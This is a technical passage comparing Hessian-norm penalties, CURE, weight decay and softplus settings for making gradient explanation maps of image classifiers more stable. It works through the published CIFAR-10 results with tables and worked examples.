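Changing β from β₁ to β₂ throughout a network leaves its function unchanged if the first layer's weights and every bias except the last layer's are multiplied by β₁/β₂, and the last layer's weights are divided by β₁/β₂. The weights of the layers in between stay the same.

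Because of this identity, the Hessian penalty can lower curvature by making the weights larger overall. A neuron with β = 10, w = 0.2 and v = 10 computes the same function as one with β = 1, w = 2 and v = 1, so its maximum curvature is 1. That is a tenth of the curvature of the original neuron in the table, but the sum of the squared weights has risen from 5 to about 100. Weight decay opposes this change because it penalises the large outgoing weight.

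Dombrowski and colleagues checked whether training with different values of β just produces rescaled copies of the same network. They converted a trained network from β = 1 to β = 10 and another from β = 10 to β = 1. Both conversions raised the average weight norm and made the norms more uneven across layers. The fifth of the six layers always had the largest weight norm in the networks they trained from scratch and compared layer by layer, including some with the Hessian penalty, but not in the converted networks. They concluded that rescaling alone cannot turn one of their trained networks into another with a different β. Their comparison rules out this exact conversion, but the penalty might still shift some weight magnitude between layers.

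### Weight decay with batch normalisation

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which takes each neuron's input, subtracts its average over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. If all the weights into the layer double, the standard deviation doubles too, so the division cancels the change and the network's function and its Hessian stay the same. In such layers weight decay can shrink the weights without reducing curvature, so a smaller weight norm isn't evidence that the function is smoother.

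Weight decay nonetheless improves these networks. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet32 on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, weight decay raised its accuracy from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. They traced the gain to the effective learning rate, which is how far each step turns the weights, since only their direction matters. This rate is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the squared weight norm, so halving the norm makes each step turn the weights about four times as far.

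To test this explanation, they trained a network without weight decay and rescaled each normalised layer after every pass through the data, so that its norm matched that of a network with weight decay. This rescaling changes the effective learning rate but not the network's predictions. Rescaling closed almost all of the accuracy gap, and applying weight decay to the final layer, which had no batch normalisation, closed the rest.

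A higher effective learning rate might also reduce curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues argued that stochastic gradient descent with a larger learning rate tends to reach solutions where the input Hessian of a class's log-probability has a smaller largest eigenvalue. They assume that training is stable and close to convergence. They also assume that a ratio comparing the size of each layer's input signals with the layer's weights and with the sensitivity of those signals to the network's input does not fall as the learning rate rises. Together with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, this suggests that weight decay could lower curvature in a normalised network even though the size of the weights has no effect on the function. This is an inference from two separate results, and it does not apply to the CIFAR-10 network of Dombrowski and colleagues, which has no batch normalisation.

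Without batch normalisation, weight decay can constrain the function directly. Zhang and colleagues studied its effect on the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value. One training method they studied, K-FAC, adjusts each step using an estimate of how strongly the weights affect the output. They found that, with K-FAC, weight decay is exactly a penalty on the squared norm of the Jacobian if the network is linear and has no biases, and its inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and unit variance. In a nonlinear VGG16 network, weight decay lowered this squared norm from 498 to 51 with K-FAC and from 564 to 142 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

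According to these numbers, weight decay made the function less steep, by a factor of about two under ordinary training. This does not mean that the function became less curved, since a linear network has no curvature however large its Jacobian.

### Shrinking the output

Scaling down the network's output can reduce the Hessian penalty without changing the gradient pattern or the relative curvature. Multiplying the output by 0.1 divides the Hessian norm by 10 and the penalty, which uses the squared norm, by 100. Training can do this by shrinking only the last layer. If six layers have equal weight norms, cutting the last one to a tenth lowers the average weight norm by just 15 per cent.

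A steep fall in the Hessian norm at a nearly constant weight norm is therefore weaker evidence for an independent mechanism than it first appears, because rescaling can cause such a fall without protecting the pattern of the explanation map. But rescaling cannot raise PCC, so a rise in PCC would show that rescaling is not the whole explanation.

Shrinking the output also raises the classification loss, because the network becomes less confident. With two classes, a score difference of 4.6 gives the correct class a probability of 99 per cent and a loss of 0.01. At a tenth of that difference, the probability is 61 per cent and the loss is 0.49. How far training shrinks the output depends on the balance between this loss and the penalty, which has strength ζ.

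Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, proposed relative curvature as the better measure for this reason. They observed that robust networks tend to have small gradients, which by themselves imply small Hessian norms, and asked whether such networks are really closer to linear. Their version divides the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian by the gradient norm plus a small constant. They found that it was stable between training and test images, whereas the ordinary measure was not.

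To a first approximation, a small input change can turn the gradient by at most the relative curvature times the length of the change. With a relative curvature of 10, a change of length 0.02 can turn the gradient by at most 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The Hessian norm alone gives no such limit. Suppose an attack moves a gradient from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), a turn of 27 degrees. If training then reduces the Hessian but reduces the gradient even more, the same attack might move the gradient from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.2). The distance has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, but the turn has grown to 63 degrees. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2022) makes the same objection to minimising the Hessian norm, which is that the gradients can still differ greatly after their lengths are normalised.

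Relative curvature depends on the weights differently from the Hessian norm. In a chain of functions with one input and one output each, every function contributes its own relative curvature multiplied by the slopes of the functions before it. (Srinivas and colleagues also include the function's own slope, apparently an indexing slip.) The size of a linear last layer therefore has no effect. For the single neuron, relative curvature is |w|·β·(1 − s′), where s′ is the slope of softplus at wx + b, and the outgoing weight v does not appear. Weight decay can lower relative curvature by shrinking the earlier layers, but shrinking the last layer only makes the output smaller.

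The two shifted bends in the table also show how much curvature and relative curvature can differ. Both bends have a curvature of about 0.002 at the training input, so the Hessian penalty is about the same for each. In the first, the neuron is on its steep, nearly straight side, and relative curvature is 0.001. In the second, the neuron is almost switched off, with a slope close to zero, and relative curvature is 20, twice the original value. The difference may matter less in a larger network, because other neurons can supply a gradient that the switched-off neuron lacks.

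### Larger weights with a lower loss curvature

If the penalty acts on the loss instead of the score, curvature can fall because the weights grow. In logistic regression, a linear two-class model with score difference w·x + b, the loss Hessian has norm p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of the correct class. With a weight norm of 4 and p = 0.99, this is 0.0099 × 16, or about 0.158. Doubling the weights and the bias doubles the score difference from 4.6 to 9.2 and raises p to about 0.9999. The factor p(1 − p) falls much more than ‖w‖² rises, so the Hessian norm drops to about 0.0065.

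None of this makes the prediction harder to change. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0, and doubling w and b leaves it in place. An attacker still has to move the input by 1.15 to reach it.

| | Original weights | Doubled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 4 | 8 |
| Loss curvature at the input | 0.158 | 0.0065 |
| Loss curvature at the boundary | 4 | 16 |
| Relative curvature of the loss at the input | 4.0 | 8.0 |
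| Distance to the boundary | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The curvature is now concentrated at the boundary, where it is four times as high as before. Relative curvature, which here equals p‖w‖, doubles along with the weights, so penalising it would not favour the change.

Making the weights slightly larger raises the loss curvature when the network gives the correct class a probability below about 92 per cent, and lowers it when the probability is higher. Zhang and colleagues note that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 typically classify all their training images correctly. The probabilities then approach 1. They saw how strong the effect can be when they compared two matrices that describe how a ResNet32's output depends on its first-layer weights. Over the first 50 passes through the data, the norm of the matrix that includes the probability factor also found in the loss Hessian fell by four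 orders of magnitude, while the norm of the matrix without that factor only doubled.

A ReLU network behaves like such a linear model within each of its flat pieces, so the same change is possible there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise the curvature of the loss, which a network could reduce on confident examples by increasing its weights, without becoming more robust. Weight decay works against this by penalising larger weights, so it has a different role beside a loss penalty than beside Dombrowski and colleagues' output penalty.

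## How is the Hessian norm penalised during training?

Dombrowski and colleagues add the squared Hessian norm at every training input to the ordinary training loss L₀:

L = L₀ + ζ · Σ ‖H(x)‖²

Here H(x) is the Hessian of the winning class's score at the input x. Computing this sum exactly would make training on images impractically slow, so the researchers estimate it with random vectors. Others penalise the curvature of the loss instead of the score, or the curvature in a single direction. The ways a network can reduce the penalty depend on which penalty is used, so a result for one does not automatically hold for another.

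Dombrowski and colleagues tried six values of the penalty strength ζ, the powers of ten from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻². For the network in the last section with a Hessian norm of 92, the squared norm is about 8,500, so an average image would add 0.0008 to the loss at the weakest setting and 85 at the strongest. By comparison, a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a log-loss of only 2.3 per image. If L₀ is also a sum over images, the weakest penalty has little effect, while the strongest forces the network to give up most of its curvature.

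They trained 120 networks, one for each combination of the six penalty strengths, five values of the weight decay coefficient λ (from 0 to 0.01) and four values of the softplus parameter β (from 0.5 to 10). Each was trained with stochastic gradient descent for at most 200 passes through the data. All used softplus, since this penalty has no effect on a ReLU network.

### Replacing the matrix with a random vector

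Training software computes derivatives with a backward pass, which works from the network's output back to its input. One backward pass gives the whole gradient of the score, but each further pass gives only one row of the Hessian. For a CIFAR-10 image, the full Hessian has 9.4 million entries and takes about 3,072 passes, and training would need it for every image at every step. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, it would have 23 billion entries and take about 150,000 passes.

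Multiplying the Hessian by a vector is far cheaper than computing it. Let v be a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Entry i of the product Hv is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvⱼ, and its square is

Σⱼ Σₖ HᵢⱼHᵢₖvⱼvₖ

On average, vⱼvₖ is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise, so only the terms Hᵢⱼ² survive. Adding them up over i gives

E‖Hv‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² = ‖H‖²

The average squared length of Hv is therefore the squared Hessian norm. Dombrowski and colleagues draw the entries of v from a normal distribution and proceed as follows at each training step:

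1. Compute the gradient ∇g of the winning class's score with one backward pass.
2. Draw v and compute v·∇g, which is a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the input, treating v as a constant. The result is Hv, at the cost of one more backward pass.
4. Add ζ‖Hv‖² to the loss.
5. Differentiate the total loss with respect to the weights and update them.

For example, suppose H has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), so its squared norm is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each entry of v be 1 or −1 with equal probability, which also gives mean 0 and variance 1. For v = (1, 1), Hv is (4, 2) and its squared length is 20. For v = (1, −1), Hv is (2, 0) and its squared length is 4. Reversing the sign of v doesn't change the squared length, so 20 and 4 are the only possible values, and their average is 12, the squared norm of H.

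A single draw estimates the norm of this matrix poorly, giving 4.5 or 2.0 when the true value is 3.5. In their image networks, however, Dombrowski and colleagues found a relative error of only about 6 per cent with one draw, and concluded that one draw per image is enough in practice.

The difference probably comes from the number of curved directions. When many directions contribute, the random errors largely cancel. If the random vector has normally distributed entries, the average error would be about 6 per cent for a Hessian whose curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, and about 54 per cent for one whose curvature all lies in one direction. The figure of 6 per cent therefore depends on the networks as well as the method, and it may not hold for a network whose Hessian has only a few large eigenvalues.

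A noisy estimate can still train a network, because it is right on average and each image gets a new random vector each time it is used. Individual steps are too strong or too weak, but they don't consistently push the network in a wrong direction.

### CURE and the finite step

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from the same identity but apply it to the Hessian of the loss ℓ. Their method, curvature regularisation or CURE, then departs from Dombrowski and colleagues' penalty in two ways. It compares the gradient at two inputs a finite distance apart, and it does so in one chosen direction instead of a random one. The penalty is

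‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z is a vector of length 1 and h is the size of the step. If the loss is close to quadratic over that distance, the difference between the gradients is about h·Hz, so the penalty is about h²‖Hz‖².

The step size h sets the distance over which the gradient should stay constant. In a ReLU network, a finite step can also cross a kink that the exact Hessian at a point misses, as an earlier section showed. Training can then adjust the weights to reduce the difference between the gradients at the two ends of the step, but it could not reduce a Hessian that is already zero.

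A piecewise-linear loss with a single input could have a slope of 1 up to x = 1, 3 between x = 1 and x = 1.2, and 1 beyond that. At a training input of x = 0.5, its second derivative is zero.

| Step size h | Slope at 0.5 + h | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

The shortest step stops before the kink. The longest one crosses two kinks whose effects cancel, so the penalty detects neither. CURE therefore measures change farther from the point than the Hessian there does, but it compares the gradients only at the two ends of the step.

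Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the direction z to the sign of each entry of the loss gradient, scaled to length 1. Each direction requires another backward pass, and a random one would mostly miss the directions of high curvature, because they had found that the loss Hessian has only a few large eigenvalues. The loss gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature, as their earlier alignment measurements suggested. They take its signs because they test the network against attacks that limit the change in each pixel, and they report almost identical results with the gradient itself. A one-step attack would choose the same point, x + hz. One-step adversarial training lowers the loss at such a point, whereas CURE penalises the difference between the gradients there and at x.

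How much curvature a single direction captures depends on the gradient. With the matrix from the previous example and gradient signs (1, 1), ‖Hz‖² is 10, close to the maximum of 11.7 for any vector of length 1. With signs (1, −1) it is only 2, so the penalty would barely reflect the matrix's strongest curvature. During fine-tuning, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also estimated the full norm of the loss Hessian, using 100 random directions on each of 1,000 images. The full norm fell along with ‖Hz‖, which suggests that their single direction was an adequate proxy for it on the networks they trained.

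### CURE's settings

CURE fine-tunes a network that has already been trained. On CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-28×10 for 20 more passes through the data. They used the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate that fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. The penalty strength, γ, was 4 for the smaller network and 8 for the larger.

They raised h steadily from 0 to 1.5 over the first five passes, then kept it there. Raising h widens the neighbourhood and also strengthens the penalty, which is roughly proportional to h². With h = 1.5, a γ of 4 is equivalent to a weight of 9 on ‖Hz‖², and a γ of 8 to a weight of 18. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, they set h to 1.25 and increased γ from 4 to 8 and then 12. They don't give a weight decay coefficient for any of these runs.

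It is unclear which pixel scale the step size h = 1.5 refers to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. Because z has length 1 and 3,072 entries, a step of 1.5 then changes each value by 0.027, about 300 times less than the attacks with ε = 8 that they test against. If h refers to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, which many training programs use, the change is equivalent to 6.9 out of 255, close to the size of the attack. The second reading fits better with a penalty meant to cover more than the immediate surroundings of an input, but they do not mention any rescaling. Anyone who reuses the value 1.5 needs to establish which scale applies, because the two readings differ by a factor of 255.

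### Penalising the most curved direction

An attacker can choose the direction in which to change an input, so some researchers penalise only the largest curvature at each input. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* adds the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian to the training loss, a method called smooth surface regularisation. It computes this eigenvalue with the closed formula for ReLU networks from the first section, which needs only the class probabilities and the input gradients of the class scores. With ten classes, the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues are those of a ten-by-ten matrix, and the gradients take ten backward passes instead of 3,072.

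The formula contains no second derivatives of the network. A network can therefore lower the eigenvalue by making its score gradients smaller or its predictions more confident, without moving or softening any kinks. Weight decay can also make the gradients smaller, as it did in the VGG16 network of the last section, so penalising the eigenvalue may overlap with weight decay more than Dombrowski and colleagues' penalty does.

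The penalty multiplies the eigenvalue by 0.3 and by a further factor of one million, which is meant to bring it to the same scale as the ordinary loss. An eigenvalue of one millionth therefore adds 0.3 to the loss. The loss curvature at a training input can thus be very small, at least in the units of that experiment.

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, search for the most curved direction instead of using a formula. They start with a random vector v of length 1 and take ten steps, each time moving v a little in the direction that increases ‖Hv‖ and scaling it back to length 1. With the example matrix, a start at (1, −1)/√2 and their step size of 0.1, ‖Hv‖ rises from 1.41 to 2.08 after one step and 3.40 after ten, close to the largest eigenvalue of 3.41. By Danskin's theorem, they can then treat the final v as a constant when computing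 the weight updates.

Their penalty acts on the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score, so the individual scores can be sharply curved, provided they curve together. The penalty also includes the size of each difference's gradient, which, like the curvature, affects how far an attacker has to move the input. With ten classes there are nine differences, so the search takes 90 updates per image. Mustafa and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of small greyscale images, and replaced ReLU with a smooth activation. They gave the curvature term half the weight of the gradient term, and multiplied their weighted sum by 0.02 on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST.

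Mustafa and colleagues also question CURE's use of the gradient direction. On an undefended MNIST network, they compared ‖Hv‖ for the gradient direction with ‖Hv‖ for the direction their search found. The gradient often gave a clearly lower value, with a typical gap of around 5 and much larger gaps for some images. They concluded that the gradient is not a reliable substitute for the most curved direction.

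This objection is weaker than it looks, because they measured the Hessian of a score difference, whereas CURE uses the Hessian of the loss. As an earlier section showed, the log-loss adds a curvature term that lies exactly along the gradient of the score difference. The gradient may therefore be a good choice for the loss but a poor one for the scores. Some doubt remains, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average alignment of only 0.43 in their undefended network, and fine-tuning with CURE begins with such a network.

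Local linearity regularisation, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, does without the Hessian altogether. It considers every change δ within the limit allowed to an attacker and penalises the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation:

max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

If the loss is exactly quadratic, the gap is ½|δᵀHδ|, and its maximum over changes of length r is ½r² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. For the example matrix with r = 0.1, this maximum is 0.017. For other functions, the gap also reflects kinks and higher-order effects anywhere in the neighbourhood. Training has to search for the worst δ, much as an attack does, and may underestimate the maximum gap if the search fails.

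### Exact Hessians for small tables

Calculating the Hessian exactly is feasible when the input has few values. A table with 20 columns gives a 20-by-20 Hessian, which takes about 20 backward passes. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained networks with an exact Hessian norm penalty on three tabular datasets, Adult, Bank and COMPAS. They trained others with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue. Both penalties took too much computation for their image and graph data, so they used a finite-difference estimate there.

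They attribute that estimate to Dombrowski and colleagues, but it is closer to CURE. It compares the gradients at two points separated in the direction of the gradient's signs, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues use a random vector and exact derivatives. It also acts on the probability of the predicted class, so it includes the curvature of the function that turns scores into probabilities. Its step is much smaller than 1, so it loses most of CURE's ability to detect distant kinks. Results for this baseline are therefore indirect evidence about the penalty that Dombrowski and colleagues proposed.

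Chen and colleagues consider a Hessian penalty insufficient on its own, because users mostly look at the few features with the highest scores. If two features have almost equal scores, a slight change in the gradient can reverse their order. Their method, R2ET, penalises the Hessian norm and also rewards a wide gap between the scores of the top features and the rest.

| Penalty | Acts on | Where it looks | Direction |
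|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | score of the winning class | at the training input | all, through random vectors |
| CURE | loss | at the training input and one point a step away | signs of the gradient |
| *Smoothed Geometry* | loss, by a formula for ReLU networks | at the training input | most curved |
| Mustafa and colleagues | differences between scores | at the training input | most curved, by search |
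| Local linearity regularisation | loss | throughout a neighbourhood, by search | the worst change found |
| Chen and colleagues, exact | probability of the predicted class | at the training input | all |
| Chen and colleagues, estimated | probability of the predicted class | at the training input and one point very close to it | signs of the gradient |

The penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues fits the argument about explanation maps most directly, because it penalises the score's curvature in every direction, and the map is the gradient of that score. Its weakness is that it is computed only at the training input. CURE and local linearity regularisation also use nearby points, but they act on the loss, which a confident network can flatten without becoming harder to fool.

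### What the penalties cost

In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented CURE as an alternative to adversarial training that takes less computation. It needs two backward passes to compute the penalty, while a strong attack needs around ten. CURE also fine-tunes an existing network for 20 passes through the data, whereas adversarial training usually starts from scratch. Chen and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes more computation than R2ET, which also needs two backward passes, by a factor equal to the number of steps in the attack.

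These counts overstate the saving somewhat because they leave out the weight update. Once adversarial training has found the attacked input, it updates the weights with an ordinary backward pass. Training with a curvature penalty requires differentiating through the input gradients, which takes more time. It also takes more memory, because the software must store the intermediate results of the earlier passes.

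Mehrpanah and colleagues reported in 2026 that training with explicit curvature penalties takes about four times as long as ordinary training. They timed a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, on a single type of graphics processor, and described the extra time and memory as prohibitive for large models. Their figure covers a family of methods that use second derivatives or compare nearby points, so it is a rough guide to the training time for any one penalty.

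The two accounts are compatible, since one compares the penalty with adversarial training that uses a ten-step attack and the other with training that has no defence. The penalty may need as much computation as adversarial training with a single-step attack, as Mehrpanah and colleagues reported a similar overhead for both. Weight decay adds almost no computation. The Hessian penalty can make training four times as computationally demanding, so an engineer has little reason to use it unless it provides protection that a larger λ cannot.

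## What happens to the Hessian and the weights when each is penalised?

Dombrowski and colleagues measured both norms in a 2020 paper (published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2022) and concluded that the Hessian penalty lowers the Hessian norm greatly and the weight norm "only minimally". The claim about the weights fits networks with moderate weight decay and a weak penalty, but in networks with β = 10 and no weight decay, the penalty shrank the weights by 18 to 43 per cent. Smaller weights still explain little of the protection, because weight decay that shrank the weights to the same size left the explanation maps far less stable than the penalty did.

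### The networks and the noise test

All the networks had the same design, with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Max pooling followed every second convolution, keeping only the largest value in each block of four neighbouring values. Each network had about 1.1 million weights, 94 per cent of them in the fifth layer.

Dombrowski and colleagues used five values of the weight decay coefficient λ: 0, 0.00005, 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.01. For each value they trained one network with ReLU and four with softplus, one for each β of 10, 5, 1 and 0.5. That makes 25 networks without the Hessian penalty. The 120 penalised networks described in the last section use the same 20 softplus settings, each at six penalty strengths.

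To test the explanations, they added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The noise level ν is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the range of pixel values. They used levels of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025, which are standard deviations of about 1.3, 2.6 and 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 255. At these levels the network's accuracy falls only slightly, but its gradient maps change a great deal.

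Dombrowski and colleagues computed the gradient map of each image with and without noise. They then added up the absolute values over the three colour channels, scaled each map to sum to 1, and calculated the PCC between the two maps. Taking absolute values discards the sign of the gradient, so the two-neuron toy network from the earlier sections, in which one entry of the gradient changed sign, would score as perfectly stable. PCC values from here on are averages over the test images at ν = 0.025, unless another level is given.

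### Weight decay and softplus without the penalty

Weight decay lowered both norms together. These are the results for softplus networks with β = 10 and no Hessian penalty:

| λ | Weight norm | Hessian norm | PCC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.01 | 503.61 | 0.34 | 85.61 |
| 0.00005 | 22.91 | 298.79 | 0.39 | 86.36 |
| 0.0005 | 11.24 | 91.68 | 0.49 | 88.84 |
| 0.005 | 4.81 | 9.54 | 0.64 | 86.13 |
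| 0.01 | 3.48 | 5.42 | 0.66 | 80.44 |

Over the whole range, the Hessian norm fell roughly with the square of the weight norm, so halving the weight norm cut the Hessian norm to about a quarter. This dependence is much weaker than in the theoretical upper bound.

The benefit for explanations levelled off. Raising λ from 0.005 to 0.01 increased the PCC by only 0.02 and reduced accuracy by almost six percentage points. The ReLU networks followed the same pattern, and their PCC rose from 0.32 at λ = 0 to 0.64 at λ = 0.01.

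Lowering β reduced curvature without shrinking the weights. At λ = 0, going from β = 10 to β = 0.5 cut the Hessian norm from 504 to 39 and raised the PCC from 0.34 to 0.67, while the weight norm only went from 30.0 to 28.8. (The caption of the corresponding plot gives the opposite direction for β, evidently by mistake.)

Replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 10 helped mainly against weak noise. At λ = 0, it raised the PCC from 0.73 to 0.81 at ν = 0.005, but only from 0.32 to 0.34 at ν = 0.025. This is probably because the softplus bend is still narrow at β = 10, and strong noise carries the input across it.

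### How much the penalty shrinks the weights

With β = 10, the two norms changed as follows when the penalty became stronger:

| ζ | Weight norm, λ = 0 | Hessian norm, λ = 0 | Weight norm, λ = 0.0005 | Hessian norm, λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.01 | 503.61 | 11.24 | 91.68 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 24.72 | 56.77 | 10.95 | 35.47 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 22.45 | 21.47 | 10.76 | 17.68 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20.59 | 8.49 | 9.98 | 7.27 |
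| 10⁻⁴ | 19.14 | 3.23 | 9.20 | 3.08 |
| 10⁻³ | 17.91 | 1.19 | 8.42 | 1.10 |
| 10⁻² | 17.08 | 0.43 | 7.67 | 0.41 |

At λ = 0.0005, the weakest penalty cut the Hessian norm by 61 per cent. It cut the weight norm by 3 per cent, which fits the description "only minimally", but the strongest penalty cut the weight norm by 32 per cent. Without weight decay, even the weakest penalty cut the weight norm by 18 per cent, and the strongest cut it by 43 per cent.

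The shrinkage looks smaller in the plot that Dombrowski and colleagues cite for their claim. They describe each point as an average over all the networks trained with the same ζ, whatever their λ and β. In their published figures, the average weight norm falls by 20 per cent, from 12.5 at ζ = 10⁻⁷, the weakest penalty, to 10.0 at ζ = 10⁻², while the average Hessian norm falls from 21.7 to 0.36. But the plot omits the unpenalised networks, whose average weight norm is 14.3. Measured from there, the drop is 30 per cent. The averages also include networks in which strong weight decay had already made the weights small. At λ = 0.01 and β = 10, the strongest penalty lowered the weight norm by only 10 per cent.

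Interpolating between the results for weight decay alone gives a Hessian norm of about 350 at a weight norm of 24.7, but the penalised network with that weight norm had a Hessian norm of 57. At a weight norm of 17.1, the interpolated value is about 180, and the penalised network had 0.43. The penalty therefore lowered curvature mostly by some means other than shrinking the weights overall.

### Networks with equal weight norms

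The first section described a stricter test, comparing networks with equal weight norms. Dombrowski and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their figures for every network allow it. With λ = 0.00005 and no penalty, the weight norm was about 23 for every β. For each β, one of the networks trained with the penalty and no weight decay had a weight norm close to this.

| β | PCC with neither | Weight norm, weight decay only | PCC, weight decay only | ζ | Weight norm, penalty only | PCC, penalty only |
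|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 22.91 | 0.39 | 10⁻⁶ | 22.45 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 22.97 | 0.46 | 10⁻⁶ | 23.41 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 22.73 | 0.62 | 10⁻³ | 23.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 23.76 | 0.67 | 10⁻² | 23.36 | 0.90 |

At β = 10, weight decay raised the PCC by 0.05 and the Hessian penalty raised it by 0.39. If smaller weights raise the PCC equally whichever method produces them, they account for about an eighth of the penalty's effect. At β = 0.5, weight decay of this strength did not raise the PCC.

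The comparisons at β = 10 and β = 5 are the cleanest, because the two networks differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. At β = 1 and β = 0.5, reducing the weight norm to 23 required a much stronger penalty, and the penalised networks were 3 to 4 points less accurate.

One objection is that an average weight norm can hide changes in individual layers. Suppose the fifth of six layers has a norm of 60 and the others have norms of 12, for an average of 20. Halving the norm of the last layer would lower the average by only 5 per cent. The penalty might shrink the layers that matter most for curvature and leave the large fifth layer unchanged. The published table contains only the averages, so readers cannot use it to check whether this happened.

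A more extreme pair of networks makes this account unlikely. One, trained with β = 10, λ = 0.01 and no Hessian penalty, had a weight norm of 3.48, a PCC of 0.66 and an accuracy of 80.4 per cent. The other, trained with ζ = 10⁻² and no weight decay, had a weight norm of 17.08, a PCC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 80.1 per cent. The network with the Hessian penalty had much more stable explanations at nearly the same accuracy, although its weight norm was about five times as large.

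Dombrowski and colleagues report that the layer norms within a network tend to be within a factor of ten of one another. If that holds for the penalised network here, the product of its six norms must be at least 300 times the largest possible product for the network with weight decay. Uneven shrinkage could hardly make up for that difference.

### Networks with equal Hessian norms

Two networks with similar Hessian norms had different PCCs, so the Hessian norm alone does not determine how stable the maps are. With β = 10, λ = 0.005 and no penalty, the Hessian norm was 9.54 and the PCC 0.64. With no weight decay and ζ = 10⁻⁵, the Hessian norm was 8.49 and the PCC 0.84. The two networks had similar accuracies, 86.1 and 85.6 per cent, but very different weight norms, 4.81 and 20.59.

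Relative curvature may explain the gap, because PCC ignores the overall size of the gradient. Strong weight decay probably shrinks the gradient as well as the Hessian, as it did in the VGG16 network of Zhang and colleagues. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the Hessian norm is 9, noise at ν = 0.025 would change the gradient by about 0.22, to a first approximation. A change of that size at right angles to the gradient would turn a gradient of length 1 by about 13 degrees and one of length 0.25 by about 42 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues do not list gradient norms, so this remains a hypothesis.

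Kinks near the test images could also contribute. Max pooling creates a kink wherever a different one of the four values becomes the largest, because the gradient then jumps to a different route through the network. Even a softplus network with max pooling therefore has kinks, which the penalty cannot act on directly.

How PCC falls as the noise grows gives some evidence for this. Where a function is smooth, the change in the map is roughly proportional to the noise, and the gap between PCC and 1 grows with the square of that change, so doubling weak noise should make the gap about four times as large. If the change comes mostly from crossing kinks, the number of crossings grows in proportion to the noise, and the gap should only about double.

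When the noise level rose from 0.005 to 0.01, the gap doubled from 0.09 to 0.18 for the network with λ = 0.005 and no penalty, and rose from 0.11 to 0.20 for the ReLU network with the same λ. For the penalised network it rose from 0.02 to 0.05, which is less than a fourfold increase even allowing for rounding. So even at these noise levels, the Hessian norm at the original image may be a poor guide to how much the map changes, especially in the network with strong weight decay. Averaging over images that differ greatly in sensitivity could also make the increase smaller, so the pattern does not prove that kinks are responsible.

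### Combining the penalty with weight decay

The penalty added much less when weight decay was already strong. These are the PCC values for β = 10:

| λ | ζ = 0 | ζ = 10⁻⁷ | ζ = 10⁻⁶ | ζ = 10⁻⁵ | ζ = 10⁻⁴ | ζ = 10⁻³ | ζ = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.00005 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
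| 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

A penalty of ζ = 10⁻⁶ raised the PCC by 0.39 without weight decay, by 0.24 at λ = 0.0005 and by only 0.02 at λ = 0.005. This is partly because the same ζ adds less to the loss when the Hessian norm is already small. For an image with the average Hessian norm, it would add about 0.25 in the unpenalised network with λ = 0, but only about 0.0001 in the network with λ = 0.005. Stronger penalties still helped at λ = 0.005, where ζ = 10⁻² raised the PCC from 0.64 to 0.88.

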